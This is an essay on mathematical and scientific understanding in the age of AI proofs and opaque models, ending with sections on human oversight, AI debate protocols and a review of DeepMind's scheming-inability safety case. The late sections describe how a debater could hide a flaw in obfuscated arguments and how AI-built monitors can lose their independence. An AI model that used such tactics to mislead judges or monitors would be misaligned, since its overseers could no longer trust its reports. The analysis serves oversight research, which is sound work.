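McBurnett describes a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude under his direction, that identifies exactly which steps are taken on trust. He also reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, provided that three published theorems hold. Using a result on new problems is one sign of understanding, but this extension doesn't show that any person understood the method, because Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems.

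Alpöge can state the key idea in a sentence, but he admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it requires. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a machine's summary, and he warned that the summary might make no sense. He would probably struggle to find an error planted in those parts.

On December 1 the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge about the proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows how much mathematicians want an explanation. Whether they get one will depend on how many of them can later give such talks themselves.

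### Masullo's proof

People might also come to understand why the theorem is true from a different proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). The number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months, and it had looked good to him so far. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

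About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by Masullo's own account the draft was far from ready. By the end of November about ninety people and their coding agents had formalized it in Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

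Masullo therefore does not have a proof. The step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis is true, but using Alpöge's theorem to justify it would make the rest of his argument pointless. If someone proved that step directly and repaired the false statements, people might have a readable proof. So far, no one has learned from this route why the theorem is true.

### Whether the gap is temporary

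Writing before the Riemann proof appeared, Gamburd expected unreadable proofs fairly soon because of how companies train AI systems. A proof checker can easily check whether a system's proof is valid, and training rewards valid proofs whether or not people can read them. Alpöge's 17 million lines are roughly what we would expect from this argument.

But the argument is mainly about what a system produces first. A computer can count lines as easily as it can check validity, so companies could easily train systems to shorten proofs too. Readability is harder to reward because people have to judge it, and they are slow, which may be one reason AI still explains mathematics badly. McBurnett quotes Tao as calling its record on exposition "decidedly mixed," because it tends to dwell on trivialities and say too little about the interesting parts. The remark about numbers other than 1/2 is a good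 example. Bad writing is a much smaller problem than ideas people cannot grasp, because people can rewrite it.

Haste also explains part of the gap. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way they can explain. Alpöge announced his proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he expects much shorter arguments to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement.

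One might expect a system that can prove a theorem to be able to explain it. McBurnett notes that AI did much of the drafting and cross-checking in all the recent attempts to explain the Riemann proof. He cites Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-made mathematics into something people can use. This might not always work, because when thousands of agents each produce a piece of a proof, perhaps none of them has a view of the whole. A theorem might also be true only because a huge number of cases happen to work out, in which case there is no further reason to give. Neither problem would make the ideas impossible to grasp.

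Gamburd reports that when Timothy Gowers surveyed AI's results in August 2026, they were mostly counterexamples, found through wide knowledge and a willingness to search where people would expect little. Gowers wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are new and surprising but come to seem natural in hindsight. If a method passes this test, people have come to understand it. Alpöge thought the chain of √X theta lifts would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and then asked what else it could have been. That is the kind of reaction Gowers was looking for, but Alpöge co-discovered the proof, and other number theorists have yet to give their verdict.

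Peter Sarnak, another number theorist, has proposed a harder test, which he named after AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. In the AlphaZero test, a prover gets no outside data or theory and has to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan studied a sequence that begins 1, −24, 252, −1472 and conjectured that for every prime p, the pth number, ignoring its sign, is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using abstract geometry that had taken other mathematicians decades to develop.

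Sarnak expects the prover to fail, both here and on most other theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. Theories also let mathematicians explain proofs to each other. If he is right, a machine that proves deep theorems will have to borrow human theories or invent its own, and people might be able to learn the new ones. If he is wrong, mathematicians could know that important statements are true without understanding why. Sarnak says they would then have to rethink what mathematics is.

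Neither of the 2026 proofs tests his prediction, because both drew on human theory. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of connections between number theory and symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Perhaps no single person knows all of that mathematics, but people created it and specialists can explain its parts, so the proof is unlikely to be beyond human understanding. If a prover passed Sarnak's test, its proof might contain nothing familiar for people to start from.

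## Science by accurate but opaque models

To confirm a predicted protein shape, someone has to make the protein, measure its shape and compare the result with the prediction, because no program can confirm the prediction the way Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands. Scientists now use AI models whose predictions do very well in such comparisons, even though no one can follow how the models reach their answers and often no one knows why the answers are right.

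### How a model works and why it is right

The philosopher Humphreys (2008) introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, the inability to know all the steps behind a result, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He defines it relative to a person and a time, so a program can be opaque to its users but clear to the person who wrote it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that a person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them all. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a deadline, because an explanation that arrives after a decision doesn't help the person who had to make it.

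Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every number in it and rerun the calculation. But Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that the numbers have no clear meaning in terms of the phenomenon the network models, so reading them doesn't reveal what rule the network follows.

Not knowing how a model works is different from not knowing why its prediction is true. Suppose a chemist wants to know where a drug attaches to a protein. She looks up the most similar drug and protein whose joint structure is known, and copies the drug's position. She knows exactly how this method works, but she can't learn from it why the drug attaches there.

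An opaque model can also help people find an explanation they understand. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its "signature", a number they calculate by algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They then worked out which three measurements most affected its predictions and used them to guess a formula. The formula needed correcting, but it led them to a theorem with an ordinary proof. They know why the theorem is true, although the network remains opaque.

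### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years. By 2021 scientists had measured the structures of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences. AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, predicts the structures instead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its second version.

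AlphaFold starts from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species. It can also use known structures of similar proteins. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other that restores the fit, so two positions that keep changing together across the related sequences are probably close together in space.

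The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of positions in the protein, and updates each from the other through 48 blocks. Its designers built some geometry into these updates. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A final stage places the amino acids in space, starting with all of them at one point. The network then runs again on its own output to improve it, and produces a position for every atom except the hydrogens.

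AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Its designers trained a small extra network to estimate, from AlphaFold's internal state, how well the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction agree with the real ones. They trained it on proteins with measured structures, for which they could calculate this agreement. For a protein with no measured structure, the estimate serves as the confidence score. Jumper and colleagues tested the score on 10,795 protein chains. Chains with a confidence score of 90 had a true agreement score of about 89 on average, though individual chains varied.

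The big test of AlphaFold's accuracy was CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition held every two years since 1994. The organizers collect proteins whose structures are still secret, and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction. AlphaFold's median error for the backbone, the protein's main chain, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. This score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of the right place. A prediction with 80% of them within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all within 4 Å would score 92.5.

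The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, thought the AlphaFold team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. To find out, Lupas and colleagues entered a protein in the competition whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, despite having X-ray data on it. Nobody could have leaked the answer because nobody had it. AlphaFold's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure.

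### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

Lupas and colleagues conclude that, for most proteins that fold, AlphaFold can predict the structure from the sequence if it has the databases to draw on. But it doesn't show the path the chain takes as it folds, or how the structure changes when conditions change or the protein interacts with its partners.

How a protein reaches its folded shape is a puzzle. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No protein could pass through them all, yet many fold in less than a second. According to *Partition Function Zeros and Heat Capacity Decomposition Reveal HP Protein Foldability*, published in November 2025, scientists still have no complete theory of folding based on physical principles.

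Some people object that a real solution would require understanding. Lupas and colleagues dismiss this objection as a matter of semantics, which is fair for a biologist who only needs a structure. But someone who understood why a protein folds as it does could also predict what would happen if part of it were different, and researchers have recently tested AlphaFold's successors on such changes.

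### Physics or patterns

Co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, predict how a protein and a small molecule such as a drug fit together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of them on CDK2, a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In three separate tests, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with the smallest amino acid, with a bulky one that fills the pocket, and with ones whose properties are roughly opposite to those of the originals. Most of the predictions still put the ATP in or near its old position, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

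They then repeated the test on 285 other complexes, each a protein together with the molecule it holds, using AlphaFold 3 alone. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in its old position after they had ruined the pocket. Its confidence scores were little help in spotting these errors. Among complexes that scored above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its old position.

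Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of the CDK2 changes to find out whether ATP should still bind. ATP was bound 61% of the time with the original pocket and 42% of the time with the smallest amino acids, so a model that leaves it in place in the second case is not far wrong. With the bulky or opposite amino acids, ATP was never bound, so predictions that leave it in place are clearly wrong.

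This probably happens because a protein with 11 changes still resembles the same relatives, so the database search gives the model the same related sequences and the prediction barely changes. The models did respond to some changes. As the researchers blocked more of the parts of a glucose molecule that hold it in place, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four co-folding models on 2,600 complexes that became public after the models' training cutoff. The more closely a complex resembled something in the training data, the more often all four models got it right. A conventional physics-based program, given the correct shape of the pocket, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not harder in themselves. On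 the most familiar complexes, an idealized version of the chemist's copying method was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

Škrinjar and colleagues think AlphaFold 2, by contrast, did learn to handle unfamiliar proteins, because billions of protein sequences contain evidence about which amino acids touch. Drug molecules have no comparable record. AlphaFold's success in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust its successors on a new drug.

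A third study, Hasyim's *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), examined how often proteins change shape in the model Boltz-2 by sampling the range of structures it produces for each protein, including very rare ones. Chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments but only 0.0025% of the time in Boltz-2, which is too low by a factor of 18,000. For Src, a protein that switches between an inactive and an active form, Boltz-2 never produced the active form. Yet the parts that moved most in the model were the ones that move when Src switches on, and they moved in the right direction.

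Boltz-2 did better with the protein p38α, which has two pockets. It put one compound in the first pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second compound that belongs there, the first compound moved to the other pocket 99.99% of the time, as it does in experiments. Both arrangements resemble structures in the training data, so the model may have memorized them. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorized some structures. That seems right, so a user can't tell from one correct prediction whether it came from learned physics or memorization.

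Physics still adds information in practice. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,766 artificial proteins that researchers had designed to attach to a target and then tested. Physics-based scores helped identify the ones that worked, beyond what the prediction models' confidence scores could do alone.

### Forecasting hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, performed well in the 2025 season, and the center used it again in 2026.

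Forecasters learn quickly whether to trust such a model, even without knowing how the network works, because they can check each forecast against the storm's actual path within five days. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts ten days gives them about 40 forecasts to check.

But a good average can hide failures in rare cases. Forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts. If a model has forecast 30 storms of an unusual type without a serious failure, its true failure rate for that type could still be nearly 10%. Statisticians would need about 300 such storms without a serious failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, and that many might take decades to occur in the Atlantic.

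Meteorologists also know the equations that govern the atmosphere and run conventional models that solve them, whereas biologists have no equivalent. When the AI forecast looks strange, a forecaster can compare it with one based on physics. She can also explain to the public why a storm is likely to turn north, even if she can't explain how the network predicted it.

### Whether a good record is enough

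Durán and Formanek think people can be justified in believing a result even if nobody can follow the steps behind it. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, requires that the result come from a process that produces true results most of the time, and that people have grounds for calling the process reliable. They list four ways to get such grounds: people can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output matches observations, see whether models with different structures agree, look at the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and ask experts.

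The hurricane model fits this view well, because forecasters can keep checking it against new observations and compare it with models that work very differently. AlphaFold fits less well. Durán and Formanek had in mind simulations, which start from equations. AlphaFold does not solve equations of folding, so no one can check it by checking the solutions. Agreement between co-folding models is also weak evidence, because the leading ones have similar designs and were trained on much the same data. When several of them leave ATP in a pocket that can no longer hold it, the errors probably have the same cause.

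A bigger problem is that a process is reliable only for some range of cases. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in a popular benchmark closely resemble something in the training data. A model's success rate on that benchmark is therefore the wrong one for a chemist working on an entirely new kind of molecule. To find the right one, she needs to know which differences between molecules matter. So relying on a track record sometimes requires understanding the subject, though not the model.

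### Whether an opaque model can give understanding

Emily Sullivan is more optimistic about what people can learn from opaque models. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* asks whether scientists who use such models are giving up understanding for some other benefit. Sullivan thinks the problem lies mostly outside the model, in *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. If scientists have good evidence that a skin-cancer classifier responds to features of a mole that indicate cancer, they can learn about cancer from it without tracing every calculation. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) summarizes her view as holding that, without such evidence, the model shows only how the phenomenon might work.

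This explains well why AlphaFold 2 deserves more trust than its successors do when they make predictions about drug molecules. Biologists know why related sequences carry information about structure, and they learned from AlphaFold's success that the sequences carry nearly enough information to determine it. For drug molecules the evidence is poor, and the tests by Masters and colleagues can be read as attempts to measure link uncertainty.

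But people can know that a model responds to real causes without knowing what those causes are or how they work. Biologists could have excellent evidence that AlphaFold picks up on the right features of a protein and still be unable to explain how the chain folds in under a second. In the hurricane case, the link is strong mainly because meteorologists already understand storms. They can check that the model responds sensibly to a nearby area of high pressure, but they learn about the model from this check and little new about hurricanes.

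Sullivan also argues, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that when a mistake would do more harm, scientists need to test the model more strictly against the world and know more about how it works. By this standard, a laboratory can choose its next experiment using a much less certain prediction than a city would need to decide whether to evacuate.

### When someone will test the answer

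Duede thinks opacity does no harm as long as scientists use a model only to decide what to investigate. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. The knot theorem is established by its proof, so it would be true even if the network had been wrong most of the time. Opacity becomes a problem when people treat the model's output as the finding, and Duede gives protein folding as an example.

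Biologists use AlphaFold in both ways. When Lupas and colleagues solved their old structure, they started from the prediction and justified the result with X-ray data. In drug discovery, chemists have used AlphaFold 2 structures to choose which molecules to test. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, published in October 2026, these structures led to about as many good molecules as experimental structures did. No one had to trust the predictions, because laboratory tests showed which molecules worked.

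Other predictions will probably never be tested. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that DeepMind has predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins, and experimenters are unlikely to measure most of them. People who look up one of these structures are treating a prediction as a finding, and the confidence score is their only sign that it might be wrong.

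Testing also corrects only false claims, so Duede's argument doesn't address missed discoveries. If a model suggests a molecule that doesn't work, laboratory tests will reveal the error. If it passes over a molecule that would have worked, no one tests that molecule, so the error goes unnoticed. Boltz-2 never shows Src in its active form, so chemists who relied on it alone would not think of designing a drug for that form. Opacity makes such blind spots harder to find, because nobody can look inside the model to see what it leaves out.

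A mayor deciding whether to order an evacuation can't wait to see whether the hurricane forecast is right, so she has to rely on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors have long been in the mayor's position, as Heidari and Mohseni's examples of anesthesia and lithium show. But both treatments had advantages that an opaque model may lack.

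An anesthetist watches the patient's pulse and breathing. If something goes wrong, he usually knows within minutes and can change the dose. A mistake harms one patient, and other anesthetists can learn from it. Feedback on the hurricane model is also fast, though one bad forecast can affect a whole coast.

Doctors still can't fully explain how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they know enough about how it enters and leaves the body to keep patients safe. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a body that is short of sodium holds on to lithium until it reaches a poisonous level. In the late 1940s, several American heart patients on low-salt diets died after using lithium chloride in place of table salt. Doctors now measure the level of lithium in the blood and warn patients about low-salt diets and certain other drugs. They would not have learned how the body handles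 lithium from a trial of whether it works.

The heart patients' deaths illustrate the unforeseen interactions that Zittrain fears as intellectual debt builds up. Many people could tolerate either lithium or a low-salt diet alone, but the combination could be fatal.

AI models already use one another's output. AlphaFold's designers had a trained version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new version on the most confident predictions together with measured structures, which made it more accurate. A drug company might also take a protein structure from one model, the position of a drug from a second and an estimate of how tightly the drug binds from a third, but Hasyim warns that errors in the structure can spoil the later calculations. If each of the three models were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73%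 of the time. *The Industrialization of Research* raises the same concern about automated laboratories, where systematic errors could build up if AI systems choose the experiments, interpret them and decide what to do next.

Zittrain's warning is too strong if it means that people can't protect themselves without a theory. Most pairs of answers never interact, and when they do, people can often test the combination instead of predicting its effects. The hurricane center compares its official forecast with what the storm did, whatever mix of tools produced the forecast. A drug developed with a dozen opaque models still has to pass a clinical trial, which will catch many mistakes no matter which model made them.

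Anesthesia is therefore a reassuring precedent when someone checks the final outcome soon enough to act on it, and when people know enough about the surroundings to notice that something is wrong. It is much less reassuring when harm takes decades to appear or is spread thinly over a large population. A trial that follows a few thousand patients for two years will probably miss a side effect that takes twenty, and it can't test the drug with every other drug that patients will take. For those risks, doctors depend on pharmacologists who know how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and an accurate prediction that the drug works doesn't provide that knowledge.

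## Whether overseers need to understand what they oversee

People might be able to oversee an AI system without understanding how it reaches its answers, as doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. Whether people can do this depends on what overseeing the system involves.

### A storm and two power lines

Suppose an AI system controls the electricity supply of a city that uses 180 megawatts (MW). Three power lines bring electricity in from outside, and each can carry up to 100 MW. A power station in the city can supply up to 90 MW, at a higher price. The company that built the controller has a machine-checked proof that if any one line fails, the other two can carry the load.

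Grid operators have long planned for single failures. They follow the *N−1 criterion*, which the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* defines as the rule that the equipment left after a failure must cope without exceeding safe limits. The controller's cheapest way to meet this rule is to import all 180 MW. Each line then carries 60 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each.

A storm brings down a row of towers that carried two of the lines. The third line now has to carry 180 MW, almost twice its limit. Safety equipment disconnects it before it overheats, and the city loses power. The proof is correct, but it covers only the failure of a single line.

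Before the company installed the controller, the operators ran the city's power station whenever they expected a storm and imported only 90 MW, which a single line could have carried. They had never written this habit down, so nobody included it in the specification.

Storms sometimes take out several power lines at once. In September 2016, storm damage to transmission lines in South Australia set off a chain of failures that cut power to 850,000 customers, almost the entire state.

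### The tasks of oversight

Oversight includes at least five tasks: choosing aims, writing specifications, noticing failure, contesting a decision, and correcting or stopping the system. These tasks require different amounts of understanding. Anyone can press a stop button, but only someone who knows about power grids would think to ask what happens when two transmission lines fail.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these include systems that look for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability. A controller that makes such decisions itself would presumably count too. A system that only warns of a coming outage does not count, because operators could run the grid safely without it. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical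 Infrastructure* reports that lawmakers have delayed the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027.

The law quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output. They must stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state.

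| Task | In the city | What Article 14 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | Deciding how much to pay for fewer blackouts | Nothing, since it takes the system's purpose as given |
| Writing specifications | Deciding which failures the grid must survive | Nothing, since the overseers' work starts with a finished system |
| Noticing failure | Seeing that the lines have less capacity to spare than before | Understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system |
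| Contesting a decision | Objecting to importing 180 MW before a storm | Disregarding or overriding the output |
| Correcting or stopping | Starting the power station | Reversing the output or halting the system safely |

In the city, the requirement to understand the controller's limitations matters far more than the stop button. An operator who knew the proof covered only one failure and had seen the weather forecast could have started the power station that afternoon. Stopping the controller after the towers fell would not have helped, because the third line would still have been overloaded.

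The EU AI Act is vague about how much overseers must understand. The 2021 draft, quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required them to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Lawmakers changed this to "properly understand", which is more realistic but still doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard it is to test whether oversight is effective. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Act more broadly for assuming that human oversight works.

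### The argument that overseers need understanding

The central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A check certifies an answer only against a specification.
2. People need to understand a domain to choose good specifications and to judge the consequences of a decision.
3. They can't get all of that understanding from the systems they oversee.
4. Machines produce results faster than people can understand them.
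5. So people will end up approving what machines do without overseeing it.

The specification gap in machine-checked proofs and the city's blackout are both examples of the first premise. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes how to prove limits on how badly a neural network could violate a grid's operating constraints. These guarantees hold only for a bounded range of inputs, so someone has to decide which conditions to include.

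### Watching the outcome

People could try to judge the controller by its results instead of against a specification. If the lights stay on and bills are low, they might conclude that it works. Forecasters judge hurricane models in roughly this way, and the method works well when failures show up quickly and often.

But someone has to choose which outcomes to watch. If the operators watch only blackouts and bills, the controller will look better than the people it replaced, because it saves the cost of running the power station. If the chance of a storm that brings down both lines is 5% each year, there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without one. The record for those years would be just as good whether or not the controller could survive such a storm. The operators would see the danger if they also tracked how much the last line would have to carry after two failures, but they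 need to understand grids to think of that.

They could also test the controller in a simulator. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs of lines and about 166 million sets of three. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, writes that even for single failures, a full calculation is too slow to repeat after every action a controller might take. Operators therefore use a faster approximation, which sometimes passes unsafe actions without warning. They have to decide which combinations of line failures to test fully, and knowing which lines share towers helps them decide.

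Engineers can put such knowledge into a rule that a machine can check. *Standard TPL-001-4*, a North American standard for grid planners, has a separate category for the loss of two adjacent circuits on the same structure, and it allows planners to let some customers lose power when that happens. The operators can apply this rule without working it out themselves, but someone still has to notice when it needs revising.

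### Ministers, boards and elections

Ministers and company boards oversee experts whose work they can't follow. An energy minister who doesn't know how to calculate the load on a power line can still set the aims, ask questions and dismiss people who fail, so it might seem that overseers don't need to understand the domain.

Other experts protect her, as they protect a patient. A regulator or an independent engineer would probably ask about two lines, and she only has to be willing to listen.

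Human oversight of experts also fails fairly often. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind argument that relied on overseeing the company's internal AI systems at least as well as its human employees. One counterargument in the review is that DeepMind asserted this standard without showing that it was adequate. The review cites the CrowdStrike outage and failures at the trading firm Knight Capital and the bank Société Générale. These resulted from operational changes that people had accepted or from lapses in oversight, and none required an exceptionally clever deceiver.

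Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result has authority through citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, even if an AI system could choose a city's aims by working out what residents want, the residents should have a say in which neighborhoods lose power first when some have to be cut off to save the rest. This argument supports leaving the choice with people whether or not they understand the grid. But residents can't make a real choice between cheaper electricity and fewer blackouts if they don't know that cheaper electricity comes with a greater risk of blackouts.

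### Checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes only a few seconds. Many harder problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. An AI system can prove that a solution exists by giving the values, and a person can check them without knowing how the system found them.

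Formal checks are also becoming much cheaper. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would take 132,800 person-hours. He bases this on an old estimate of 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI formalized it in 17 hours. Cook compares human labor with hours on the clock, so the saving in cost is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.

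Once someone names a dangerous pair of lines, one simulation is also enough to check it. But no one can give the operators a similar certificate that their list of possible failures is complete, because the list depends on what storms, falling trees and maintenance crews might do to the grid, and no one has a complete formal description of that. When answers are easy to check, people have more time to write specifications, but they still have to write them well.

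### AI systems that check one another

The operators could ask a second AI system what the specification leaves out. Any good current system would probably mention double failures, and that answer could have saved the city. People can therefore get a lot of the understanding they need from machines, and the premise that they can't get *all* of it from them is harder to defend than it first appears.

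Whether overseers need to understand what they oversee depends partly on whether different systems make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three systems misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if none of them can detect a particular 5% of flaws, all three miss at least that 5%, and adding a similar fourth system won't help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly examines whether safety methods fail independently or together.

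*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI, those tools are no longer an independent safeguard. Using systems from separate companies, trained on separate data, would reduce both problems. The operators would still have to decide which system to believe when two disagree.

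### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to do this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who is less capable than either. The judge picks a winner, and developers can use these verdicts to train the systems. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function step by step, and Bob objects to a step that uses a library (code written by others). She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check the version quickly, without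 reading the rest of the program.

The same method could work in the city. If Alice claims that the controller is safe in a storm, Bob can point out that two of the three lines share towers, which an operator can confirm on a map. If Alice then says the power station would make up the difference, Bob can answer that it takes 40 minutes to start, which the operator can check in the manual. The operator can settle the debate without reading the proof.

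Debate saves work because it follows a single path through a large argument. If a claim rests on 40 smaller claims, each of those rests on 40 more, and so on for ten levels, there are about 10¹⁶ basic claims at the bottom. Alice and Bob reach one of them in ten steps. In Irving's original theory, a judge who can solve only problems a computer can solve fairly quickly could supervise answers to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is much larger. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in theory, the judge must inspect very little of the transcript.

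### Arguments whose flaw no one can find

Irving's theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that its opponent is wrong and still lose. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 technical steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can find the mistake. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a correct one. An honest debater could also present 1,000 steps in which nobody finds a mistake, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

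They deal with it by having Alice divide her claim into smaller ones as before, while Bob only estimates how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and Bob wins unless she can show that it is wrong. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

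Some correct arguments also lose under these rules, because Alice's argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow this because they would rather reject a good argument than accept a bad one. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability, and three of them later found and fixed the mistake.

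*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kind of problem. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 do, a single error would leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

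This can save a lot of work. If the argument has three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each, he reaches a false basic claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. After 300 debates, his chance of having caught Alice is about 99%. By contrast, a complete check would cover 970,299 basic claims if there were 99 claims at each branch. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgments and uses no information about how people reach them.

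Many safety claims are as sensitive as an argument can be, because a single exception makes them false. The claim that a grid with 1,000 lines survives the loss of any two is false if just one of the 499,500 pairs is dangerous. Under these rules, Alice couldn't defend it by listing all the pairs. She would need a more robust argument, perhaps one about the grid's spare capacity. If Bob knows of a dangerous pair, he can name it, and the judge can run a simulation. Debate therefore works best when Bob can easily find a flaw that the judge would struggle to find.

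### How well debate works in practice

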